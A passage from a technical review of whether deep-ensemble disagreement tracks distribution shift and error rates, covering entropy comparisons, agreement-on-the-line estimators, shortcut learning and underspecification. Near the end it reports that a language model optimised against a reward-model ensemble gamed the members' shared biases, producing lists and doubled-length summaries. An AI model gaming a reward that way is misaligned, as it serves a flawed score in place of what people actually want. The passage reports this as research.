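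The formula also implies that larger members disagree less. With 1,000 training examples, raising D from 2,001 to 11,001 divides the variance by ten at every input.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* gives disagreement a more favourable interpretation. It splits uncertainty about the model into a part due to which data were sampled and a part due to randomness in training. Deep ensembles capture only the training part, but it appears to be the larger of the two. If so, disagreement is a real though incomplete measure of uncertainty about the model. This does not establish whether disagreement rises under shift when single-model uncertainty is held fixed.

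Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, object to treating an ensemble as a substitute for a larger network. They trained 3,000 networks, 100 for each combination of ten designs and three image datasets, and derived a formula for the expected Brier score of M members:

score with M members = score with infinitely many members + average variance / M

Adding members shrinks only the last term, which is 80% smaller with five members than with one. A larger network changes the probability each model gives to the correct class. Wang and Wang conclude that the two methods improve predictions in "completely distinct ways", even when the gains are correlated. This is a reasonable objection to inferring a shared mechanism from a correlation, but it does not affect the finding that variance hardly changed at equal U.

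### Disagreement against one network's entropy

If disagreement adds little, it should also be a poor detector of unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis tested this with five ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They used nine collections of images from outside those classes, including other ImageNet classes, nature photographs from iNaturalist, textures, medical images and random noise.

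The table shows how well four scores separated these images from familiar ones. The false-positive rates, where lower is better, are for a threshold with a true-positive rate of 95%.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean false-positive rate | False-positive rate on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 79% | 90% |
| One network's entropy | 0.860 | 62% | 59% |
| Member entropy | 0.881 | 57% | 52% |
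| Predictive entropy | 0.882 | 58% | 57% |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, even though it requires five networks. On iNaturalist it was close to useless at this threshold.

According to Xia and Bouganis, this happens because members that are uncertain about an image cannot disagree much. Mutual information is at most ln K minus member entropy. This limit seldom matters with 200 classes, since ln 200 is 5.3 nats, but it is much lower if the members spread their probability over the same few classes. With five plausible classes, total entropy is at most 1.61 nats, so a member entropy of 1.5 leaves at most 0.11 for mutual information. Two fully confident members that predict different classes have a mutual information of 0.69. A familiar image near the border between two classes can therefore have higher mutual information than a completely unfamiliar one.

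The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information performed best. This dataset contains images from outside the known classes, chosen because a trained ResNet classified them with confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the individual members were more confident on these images, which left them room to disagree. If so, disagreement may help most where a single network is confidently wrong, which is also where Abe and colleagues' summary figure is least sensitive. But because the images were selected to fool a network, they provide little evidence of how often such cases arise in ordinary use.

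When member entropy was equal, mutual information was similar on familiar and unfamiliar images in most of the plotted comparisons. It was slightly higher on textures, where predictive entropy, the sum of member entropy and mutual information, was better than member entropy alone at detecting unfamiliar images. On iNaturalist, adding mutual information made detection worse.

Averaging the members' entropies still raised the mean AUROC from 0.860 to 0.881. Xia and Bouganis see each network as a separate detector, some of whose mistakes cancel out in the average. On this account, the members' differences matter, but not because disagreement on an image marks it as unfamiliar. Switching to the "Energy" score, which uses a network's raw outputs before their conversion into probabilities, helped even more. It reached 0.886 with one network, slightly better than the best of the four ensemble scores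 based on probabilities, and 0.902 averaged over five.

### Replies to the sceptical view

Disagreement often rises on shifted inputs, which may be enough for an operator who only wants an alarm for large batches, even if it repeats single-model uncertainty. In a single run in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 had 3.2 times as much disagreement, measured by mutual information, on CIFAR-10 images as on its own test set.

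But a single network's uncertainty may give much the same warning of shifted inputs. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, measured both kinds of uncertainty for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The member entropies below are predictive entropy minus mutual information.

| Test images | Single network's entropy | Member entropy | Mutual information |
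|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10-C, strongest damage | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.176 |
| SVHN | 0.480 | 0.552 | 0.277 |

On corrupted images, mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, rose 4.8-fold, and a single network's entropy rose 4.5-fold. On SVHN, the increases were 7.5-fold and 6.6-fold. Disagreement rose slightly more in both cases, but these are averages, and an uneven mix of easy and hard inputs could produce such a difference by itself.

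Another reply is that uncertainty about a model should show the extra rise, so its absence may be a fault of deep ensembles and not of the underlying idea. Abe and colleagues demonstrate this with a Gaussian process fitted to 25 noisy points between 0 and 5. Its predictions had much higher variance between −5 and 0, where it had no data, than between 0 and 5, even at equal levels of noise. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble should not be treated as true samples from a Bayesian posterior.

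The comparison is less direct than it looks, because the Gaussian process was given the noise level, which followed the same pattern on both sides of zero and so could not change as inputs moved away from the data. A classifier's uncertainty is learned and can rise because the input is unfamiliar. When it does, comparing inputs at equal U removes part of the effect of the shift. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar problem in regression, where the estimate of noise in the data rose under shift along with the estimate of model uncertainty, although only the latter should have. Abe and colleagues' comparison is still the right one for deciding whether several networks provide more information than one, but it does not show that the networks fail to respond to shift.

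Recent studies on detecting shifted inputs offer an indirect test of this view. If a shift affected disagreement only by making each member less certain, disagreement could not outperform the best possible detector based on member uncertainty. Disagreement outperforming plain member entropy therefore suggests that it carries extra information, but doesn't prove it, because entropy may not be the best way to use that uncertainty. Even if disagreement performs worse than entropy, it may still carry information that entropy lacks.

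Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, found results that favour disagreement. They trained 19 combinations of methods to outline structures in chest scans, head-and-neck scans and photographs of the retina. The shifts included blur, noise and contrast changes, and for the retina photographs a change of camera. In theory, mutual information should detect shifted images better than member entropy, and for most models and tasks the measure expected to do better did so. Deep ensembles stood out from the other methods at detecting shifted images. They warn, however, that the members of large models can make nearly the same predictions, which leaves almost no mutual information to measure.

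The gap is smaller in the facial-expression study by Inoshita and Ueno. At the highest severity, one network's confidence detected corrupted faces with an average AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.699 for mutual information. Mutual information was 0.111 higher for pixelation and 0.077 higher for Gaussian noise, but 0.042 lower when something covered the centre of the face. Across all eleven corruptions and all severities, mutual information averaged 0.588 and confidence 0.547, with mutual information higher on nine of the eleven.

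Those comparisons set five networks against one, so they mix the benefit of disagreement with the benefit of averaging. Disagreement had a smaller lead over the members' own average entropy, 0.599 against 0.587. Most of its apparent advantage over a single network may therefore come from having five networks rather than from their disagreement.

Mutual information also barely responded to faces from another dataset, RAF-DB, with an AUROC of 0.538. Inoshita and Ueno regard this as desirable because they consider the change of dataset benign. But accuracy fell from 86% on the original test set to about 71% on RAF-DB. Differences in how the two datasets label expressions may explain some of the drop, but an operator would probably still have wanted a warning.

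One network's confidence was better than disagreement at rejecting likely mistakes. The error rate among accepted images, averaged over cut-offs, was 7.3% with confidence and 8.6% with disagreement. But disagreement was better at telling damaged images from clean but ambiguous faces, which a single score tends to reject together. With cut-offs that rejected 70% of the damaged images, disagreement kept 18.0% of the ambiguous faces, while one network's confidence kept 9.8%.

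## The view that disagreement rises with the error rate

On this view, the members of a deep ensemble disagree more on shifted inputs when the shift causes them to make more mistakes, and disagreement rises by about as much as the error rate. Some shifts do little harm, and these would raise disagreement only slightly. Operators usually worry about a shift because it may make predictions wrong. If this view is correct, they could use disagreement as a proxy for the error rate, and it would matter less whether a single network's uncertainty had also risen.

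### What disagreement proves about error

As noted earlier, two members that disagree cannot both be right, so

label disagreement ≤ error rate of member 1 + error rate of member 2

If two members disagree on 30% of a new batch, their error rates on it must average at least 15%, and calculating this bound requires no labels. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error rates. Two members that disagree on 2% of inputs may each have an error rate of 1%, or of 80% if they make nearly all the same mistakes.

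We can also work out exactly how far disagreement falls short. An input on which only one member is right adds a full count to disagreement but half a count to the average error. If both are wrong and choose different labels, the input adds one to each. If both are wrong and choose the same label, it adds one to the error and nothing to disagreement. Therefore

average error − disagreement = (share with the same wrong label) − ½ (share with exactly one member right)

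Suppose that out of 100 inputs, two members are both right on 80, only one is right on 10, both make the same mistake on 5, and both make different mistakes on 5. Disagreement and average error are then both 15%. Suppose the four counts after a shift are 50, 20, 25 and 5. Disagreement rises to 25%, but average error rises to 40%, because the members make the same mistake more often.

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) calls the share of comparisons in which two members make the same mistake the "average wrong agreement". In its worked example, five models and three inputs give 30 pairwise comparisons. Both models give the same wrong answer in 12 of them, so the wrong agreement is 0.4. Computing this number requires labels, so an operator without labels can measure disagreement but can't correct it for shared mistakes.

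### Two seeds disagree about as often as they err

The bound allows a wide range of disagreement rates, but those of trained networks tend to be close to the error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree on new inputs about as often as each is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found nearly the same in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) for two networks that share their training data and differ only in the random seed. The second result is more surprising, since one would expect networks with the same training data to make mostly the same mistakes.

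They trained residual, convolutional and fully connected networks on image datasets, at many widths, depths and batch sizes. When networks differed only in starting weights or data order, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7% with different starting weights. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 68.1% and 59.5%. Disagreement was therefore a little lower than the error even before any shift.

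The disagreement between two networks gave a usable estimate of the error rate. In a CIFAR-10 test, it differed from the error rate by 11% in relative terms, and the average over four pairs differed by about 3%.

### The proof from calibration

Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds exactly if the ensemble's votes are calibrated. Suppose we train the same network over and over with new seeds. For a given input, let v(k) be the share of these runs that predict class k, and let y be the correct class.

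1. Two new runs both predict class k with probability v(k)². They agree with probability Σₖ v(k)², so the expected disagreement is 1 − Σₖ v(k)².
2. One new run is right with probability v(y), so the expected error is 1 − v(y).
3. Calibration means that vote shares match frequencies. If we collect every case in which some class gets a vote share of q, that class is correct in a fraction q of them.
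4. To average v(y) over inputs, we add up v(k) over all classes but count it only where k is correct. By step 3, a class with vote share v(k) is correct a fraction v(k) of the time, so the average of v(y) equals the average of Σₖ v(k)².

The two expressions in steps 1 and 2 therefore have the same average.

If 80% of runs vote for class A and 20% for class B on each of 100 inputs, two runs disagree with probability 1 − 0.64 − 0.04, or 32%. If the votes are calibrated, A is correct for 80 of the inputs and B for 20. Runs err 20% of the time on the first group and 80% of the time on the second, so their average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. Error and disagreement are equal only on average over the 100 inputs, not within either group, so the equality gives no estimate of the error on a single input.

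The theorem applies under any shift that leaves the votes calibrated, but calibration often gets worse under shift, as it did in Ovadia and colleagues' tests. In this table, the share of inputs for which A is correct changes while the votes stay fixed.

| Runs that vote for A | Inputs for which A is correct | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 9.5% | 41% |
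| 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 80% | 60% | 32% | 44% |
| 80% | 95% | 32% | 23% |

If a shift makes the correct labels less predictable without changing how the runs vote, error can rise from 9.5% to 41% while disagreement stays at 9.5%. More often, the votes spread out somewhat, but too little for disagreement to keep up with the error. If the top label's vote share falls from 95% to 80% while its chance of being correct falls from 95% to 60%, disagreement more than triples, but error more than quadruples. When the votes are underconfident, as in the last row, disagreement overstates the error.

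The difference between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error of the votes, summed over all classes. This limit is loose. For the CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights, the calibration error was 0.098 and the difference was 0.030. Disagreement can also equal error without calibration, since overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

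Jiang and colleagues tested whether the equality holds under shift on PACS, a dataset of seven object classes, each shown in four styles. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four. The results below are for networks that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| Trained on → tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Photo → photo | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Cartoon → art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
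| Cartoon → sketch | 26.7% | 24.0% |
| Art → sketch | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Sketch → photo | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photo → cartoon | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photo → sketch | 71.8% | 25.0% |

They count the last three rows as exceptions and the other nine changes of style as approximate successes, although the gap for sketch to art, one of the nine, is ten percentage points. The three exceptions also had the largest calibration errors, as one would expect from the theorem.

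Disagreement rose in the exceptions too. It went from about 3% to 21% when the inputs shifted from photos to cartoons, which would set off most alarms. But disagreement of about 25% occurred with an error of 26% in one case and 72% in another, so an operator without labels could not tell which case applied. Pretraining alone doesn't explain the failures, because networks trained from random weights had an error of 78% and disagreement of 24% on the shift from photos to sketches.

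### The circularity objection

Using the theorem on new data requires knowing that the votes are calibrated there. Checking this takes labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) made this objection, and Jiang and colleagues added it as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

Calibration checked once on labelled data from the original source may not carry over to other data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ordered test images by disagreement and measured calibration as they added images with higher disagreement. Calibration got worse as they did so, even on CIFAR-10 itself, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern on ImageNet and PACS. The guarantee is thus weakest where disagreement is high, which is where an operator would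 want to rely on it.

The same experiment supports the observation better than it supports the theory. Error grew almost linearly with disagreement, and the difference between the two levelled off. Kirsch and Gal acknowledge that calibration does not explain this. Their results show that nobody can assume in advance that disagreement will equal error, and the results on PACS show that the equality sometimes fails badly, but neither rules out a fairly regular relation on many shifts.

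Kirsch and Gal also point out that the theorem's proof works for any set of class probabilities, including those of a single network. If a single network is calibrated in the same sense, the average of its U (1 − Σₖ p(k)²) equals the error rate from drawing each prediction at random from its probabilities.

Counting votes treats every member as certain, so each member's own U becomes zero and all of the ensemble's U appears as disagreement. Label disagreement can therefore come from ambiguous inputs or from real conflict between confident members. If it rises with the error rate, a single network's uncertainty might also have risen.

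### Agreement lines

An operator can use disagreement to track error even if the two aren't equal, as long as they change together in a known way. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found such a relation in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Miller and colleagues had shown that, on many shifts, a network's accuracy on the shifted data is an almost perfectly linear function of its accuracy on the original data. Baek and colleagues plotted agreement (one minus label disagreement) on the shifted data against agreement on the original data, with one point for each pair of networks. When the accuracies lay on a line, the agreements lay on nearly the same line.

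The lines are straight only after a probit transform. The probit of a proportion is the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where good networks crowd together: going from 90% to 95% adds 0.36, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.13. With slope a and intercept b, the finding is

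probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · probit(original accuracy) + b

probit(shifted agreement) ≈ a · probit(original agreement) + b

Fitting the second line requires no labels from the shifted data. One can fit a and b to the agreements, then use them in the first line to predict a network's shifted accuracy from its accuracy on labelled data from the original source. For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. An accuracy of 95% on clean images has a probit of 1.645, which the line maps to 1.192, or a predicted accuracy of 88.3% on the foggy images. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

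A second version of the estimator, ALine-D, also uses how much each particular pair agrees on the shifted data. Substituting one line into the other gives, for any two networks,

average probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ probit(shifted agreement) + a · [average probit(original accuracy) − probit(original agreement)]

Suppose two networks are each 95% accurate on clean images, and they agree on 96% of the clean images and 90% of the foggy ones. The formula gives 1.282 + 0.870 × (1.645 − 1.751) = 1.19, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 88.3% on the foggy images. This is lower than the 90% agreement rate because the networks agreed on clean images slightly more often than each was right. Each pair gives one equation, so finding every network's accuracy requires at least three networks.

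Baek and colleagues used at least 150 networks for most shifts and 50 for ImageNetV2. In the table, R² is the share of variation in agreement that the line accounts for. The last two columns give the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points, first for ALine-D and then for assuming that accuracy equals agreement.

| Shift | Accuracy slope | Agreement slope | Agreement R² | ALine-D | Plain agreement |
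|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.974 | 1.32 | 2.57 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
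| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

On the first six shifts, the agreements follow a line closely. The only shift where the two slopes differ by more than chance would explain is CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected version of CIFAR-10. The estimates are also worse there. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line well.

This last result gives the method a warning sign that requires no labels, since anyone can plot the agreements and see whether they form a line. The calibration theorem has no comparable check. However, Baek and colleagues do not prove that the lines must match. The match also seems peculiar to neural networks. Under fog, random forests and other classical models followed the same accuracy line, but their agreements followed different lines.

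Most of these networks differ in design, so they are not a deep ensemble. The members of a deep ensemble tend to have similar accuracy and to agree about equally often, so their points cluster tightly and many lines would fit them. Baek and colleagues describe how to spread the points out with little extra computation by saving copies of a network at intervals during training. Estimates from a single run were off by an average of 2.19 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

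### Scores that use the full probabilities

Because label disagreement ignores confidence, Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, replaced it with three measures of distance between two members' probabilities. One was mutual information, which they call Jensen–Shannon divergence. Another was a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The third was the Hellinger distance between probabilities p and q:

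Hellinger distance = √( ½ Σₖ (√p(k) − √q(k))² )

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Like mutual information, it is larger when two members give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6 (0.41) than when they give it 0.6 and 0.4 (0.14).

Schirmer and colleagues compared all 171 pairs among 19 networks on corrupted CIFAR images, using ALine-D with each score. Among the 22 corruptions on which every score followed a line closely, the Hellinger distance gave the smallest relative error on 17. For light fog on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.70%, against 2.26% for label disagreement. But they define the error being estimated differently for each score, as the distance between a prediction and the correct label under that score. The scores therefore seem to estimate different quantities, so a smaller relative error for the Hellinger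 distance need not mean a better estimate of how many predictions are wrong.

The advantage also disappeared when all CIFAR-10 corruptions were included, even those with weak lines. The median error was then 8.05% for label disagreement, 10.15% for the Hellinger distance and 19.62% for the Kullback–Leibler score. For every score, the lines weakened as the networks' calibration got worse. This links the lines to the calibration theorem, although the theorem does not explain them.

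The new scores did better at telling corrupted images from clean ones. At the strongest CIFAR-10 corruption, the AUROC was 0.795 for label disagreement and 0.835 for the Hellinger distance. The networks' ordinary confidence reached 0.829, so most of the improvement came from using probabilities instead of labels, and very little from comparing two networks. On CIFAR-100, the Kullback–Leibler score detected corruption best, at 0.801 against 0.775 for confidence, though it was generally the worst at estimating error.

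### Fine-tuned models

Many teams now take a model pretrained on a very large general dataset and train it briefly on their own task, instead of training a network from scratch. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether agreement lines still appear in models trained this way, using the image model CLIP and language models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The experiments varied one source of difference between members at a time: the random starting weights of the last layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of data used.

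Only different starting weights reliably produced matching lines. When the members differed in data order or data subset, their error was higher on shifted data than on the original data, but their disagreement hardly rose. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's estimates were off by 15% of the true accuracy with random last layers, 37% with different data orders and 36% with different subsets. For GPT-2 and OPT models that answer questions about Reddit posts, the figures were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%.

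A standard deep ensemble would pass this test, since each member gets its own random weights. But if every member starts from the same ready-made last layer and only the order of the data differs, most of the rise in disagreement could disappear. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, any of the three differences was enough. Light fine-tuning leaves members close to the pretrained model they share, so small training choices matter more.

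Mixing language models from different families also worked. Their accuracies lay on one line despite different pretraining data, and their agreements followed the same line. On the Reddit questions, ALine-D was off by 3.6%. ATC, which counts the predictions above a confidence cut-off chosen on the original data, was off by 19%. Assuming that performance equals agreement gave an error of 27%.

### Where the lines break

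Those comparisons leave out shifts on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less. The paper reports these shifts separately, and they show that there is little room for a weaker fit.

| Shift | Agreement R² | ALine-D error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 66% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100-C, glass blur | 0.93 | 66% | 25% |
| ImageNet-C, glass blur | 0.87 | 74% | 16% |
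| iWildCam | 0.85 | 22% | 37% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 10% | 6% |

Even with an R² of 0.93, the estimates were off by two thirds of the true accuracy. A lower R² did not always mean a larger error either, since Camelyon17 had the lowest R² and the smallest error. It seems safest to require a high R² before using the estimate, and not to infer the size of the error from a low one. A single network's confidence was a better guide to accuracy than disagreement on four of these five shifts.

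The widest test so far, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. It measures how well accuracy estimates based on agreement rank the models on each dataset, using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order. The correlation was above 0.7, the paper's threshold for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets. It reached 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.996 on ImageNetV2, but only 0.508 on iWildCam and 0.162 on CelebA (face photographs). On CheXpert (chest X-rays) and Camelyon17 it was −0.530 and −0.637, so the model with the highest estimated accuracy would tend to be one of the worse ones.

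Disagreement can produce a good ranking without matching the error rate. On PACS, the rank correlation was 0.909, although Jiang and colleagues had found that disagreement was far below the error rate for some of the same style changes.

Yu and colleagues trace the failures on CelebA to a misleading pattern in the training data. Most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, so networks trained to recognise blond hair learn to use sex as a clue. When the test set consists of blond men, they tend to answer "not blond" with high confidence. Networks that rely on the same clue give the same wrong answer, which raises the error rate without raising disagreement. To check this explanation, the researchers split PACS by object class, which creates subgroups without such a misleading clue. Agreement then ranked the models well, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.92.

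## The view that members trained alike are wrong alike

On this view, disagreement depends more on how differently the members learned to solve the task than on how far an input lies from the training data. Members with the same design, data and training procedure often rely on the same features of the input. If a shift makes those features misleading, the members can all give the same wrong answer, so disagreement stays low while errors rise. The networks that used sex as a clue to hair colour on CelebA would then be an ordinary case.

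### A shared cue

Suppose five networks are trained to tell sheep from goats using photographs in which every sheep stands on grass and every goat on rock. All five learn to judge by the ground alone, and they give a probability of 0.99 to the animal that stood on it in training. If they are then shown sheep on rock, every network will give "goat" a probability of 0.99 for every sheep.

The table compares this ensemble with one in which two of the five members learned the shape of the animal instead. Entropies and mutual information are in nats.

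| Photographs | Members' average accuracy | Member entropy | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move, either ensemble | 100% | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| After, all five use the ground | 0% | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| After, three use the ground and two the shape | 40% | 0.056 | 0.618 | 0.674 |

In the second row, no uncertainty measure changes, whether it is computed from one network or from five. With equal numbers of sheep and goats, even the share of each predicted class stays the same. The two ensembles also give identical outputs on photographs taken before the move, so an operator cannot use them to tell in advance which ensemble is running.

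### Why members might settle on the same cue

The linear model used earlier predicts disagreement here if the two cues are equally prominent. It represents each photograph by two numbers, one for ground and one for shape, each +1 if typical of sheep and −1 if typical of goats. The training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a goat on grass is (1, −1), at right angles to both. Training fixes only the sum of the two weights, so a member's answer for this goat depends entirely on its random start, and about half the members would answer "sheep" and half "goat".

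Now suppose the ground is much more prominent and enters as ±10, while shape still enters as ±1. Training changes the weights in proportion to the training input, (10, 1), so nearly all of the change is in the ground's weight. For a goat on grass, (10, −1), the part of the prediction that all members share is 99/101, or 0.98 (+1 means sheep). The random part has a standard deviation of 1.99α, which is 0.20 when α = 0.1, so practically all members predict "sheep". Their variance rises from 0 to 0.04, but their label disagreement stays practically zero.

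Real networks seem to behave more like the second case when one cue is much easier to learn than another. In *Agree to Disagree: Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) built datasets with such shortcuts. In one, each handwritten digit had its own colour during training but a random colour at test time. An ordinary network scored 12.3% on the test images, close to the 10% that colour alone would give. In another, each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a car or truck. When only the vehicle still predicted the label, accuracy was 50.0%, no better than guessing.

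They left ordinary ensembles out of these tests because they saw no use in combining networks that had learned only the shortcut. But two networks that use only colour and fit the training images must give the same digit for each colour, so they would agree on nearly every test image and be wrong on about 90% of them.

### Training members to disagree

If ordinary training leads members to the same cue, one remedy is to penalise agreement. Pagliardini and colleagues train the members one after another. Each new member has to fit the labelled data, and it also incurs a penalty for agreeing with earlier members on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. For two members and two classes, A and B, the penalty at an input is

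penalty = −ln( p₁(A) p₂(B) + p₁(B) p₂(A) )

If both members give A a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 3.92. If one gives A 0.99 and the other gives B 0.99, it is 0.02. Suppose the first member classifies images by colour. A second member that classifies by shape can still fit the training data while keeping the penalty low on an image that combines the colour of one class with the shape of the other. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified case where two binary features predict the label equally well.

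The better of the two members reached 90.2% on the coloured digits and 73.3% on the vehicles. The training images therefore contained enough information for a second solution that ordinary training had not found. But the method needs unlabelled images in which the cues appear in new combinations, and an operator who can collect suitable images already knows something about the coming shift. When the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other classes instead of cars and trucks, accuracy on the vehicles reached only 58.0%.

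In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) avoided using a second dataset by penalising agreement on the training images where the ensemble's loss was highest. They used ImageNet and ensembles of five. They built every member from the same pretrained network and trained only the last two layers, separately for each member. They then counted how many different labels the five members predicted for each image.

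Without the penalty, the average was 1.05 on the original images and 1.09 under the mildest corruption. The members disagreed very little, as one would expect when they share most of their weights. Their disagreement still grew roughly in line with the errors, since the excess over 1 nearly doubled while a single network's error rate rose from 14.6% to 24.4%.

In the version that detected corruption best, the penalty made the five members predict five different labels on practically every image, corrupted or not, so label disagreement could hardly rise. A score based on the predicted probabilities still rose, from 3.98 on the original images to 4.46 under the strongest corruption. Another version was better at detecting unfamiliar classes. Its members predicted an average of 1.36 different labels per image on the original images and 4.68 on nature photographs. Rubinstein and colleagues chose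 the versions by their scores on these same detection tests, so the figures are probably optimistic.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Members can also diverge without any penalty. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

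The runs performed almost equally well on new examples from MNLI, the dataset they were trained on. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts such as relying on shared words. For example, "the judge thanked the singer" does not imply "the singer thanked the judge", but a model that only compares words will answer that it does.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Range over 100 runs | Average disagreement between two runs |
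|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84% | 83.6% to 84.8% | 6.9% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 19% | 0% to 66% | at most 39% |
| HANS, misread passive sentences | 1% | 0% to 4% | at most 3% |

The two upper limits follow from the accuracies. On these HANS examples, a wrong answer is always "implies", so two runs can disagree only where at least one of them is right.

On the swapped sentences, the best and worst runs must disagree on at least 66% of the examples, nearly ten times the average on MNLI. Different seeds produced very different solutions there, even with the same pretrained weights. On the passive sentences, every run made the same mistake. Disagreement fell from 6.9% to 3% or less, while the error rate rose from 16% to about 99%. An operator who monitored only disagreement would have concluded that the passive sentences were easier than the training data.

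One test set, built around a few shortcuts, thus gave both results. McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many solutions that fit the training data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 models, those that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lay in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

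Whether the members of a small ensemble disagree can therefore depend on which seeds were drawn. If one run in five used sentence structure, an ensemble of five would contain no such run with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Its members would then mostly agree on the wrong answer, although another five seeds could have included a run that disagreed.

Shared mistakes were common even without a shift. All 100 runs were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 MNLI examples, which is about a third of a typical run's errors. Some of those examples are arguably mislabeled, so part of this agreement comes from the labels rather than the models.

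### Shared pre-training

McCoy and colleagues suspected that their runs would have differed even more if each had started from its own pre-training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this idea on another task in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They used T5 language models to build reward models, which score a language model's possible answers by how much people would probably like them. They pre-trained five copies of T5 at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

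On held-out data from the training source, the 25 models were about equally accurate. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers also had each model pick the best of 64 candidate summaries. Two models picked the same summary 43.3% of the time if they shared the same pre-training and 26.2% of the time if they were pre-trained separately. For the smallest size, the figures were 58.9% and 30.3%. However, the separate pre-training runs used different samples of text as well as different seeds.

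Eisenstein and colleagues call such models *underspecified*, a term they take from D'Amour and colleagues. It means that the training procedure reliably produces good results on familiar data but does not determine how the models behave on other data.

Even the ensembles with separate pre-training had members that made some of the same mistakes. When the researchers trained a language model to maximise the ensemble's average score, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Training against three of the members separately had the same effect. In another task, summaries doubled in length. All the members gave high scores to a superficial feature, so their disagreement could not correct for it.

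This is an unusually hard test because the language model's outputs keep moving towards whatever the ensemble overrates, which selects for mistakes the members share. A shift to a new camera or hospital involves no such selection, so it would probably cause fewer shared mistakes.

### Language models from different developers

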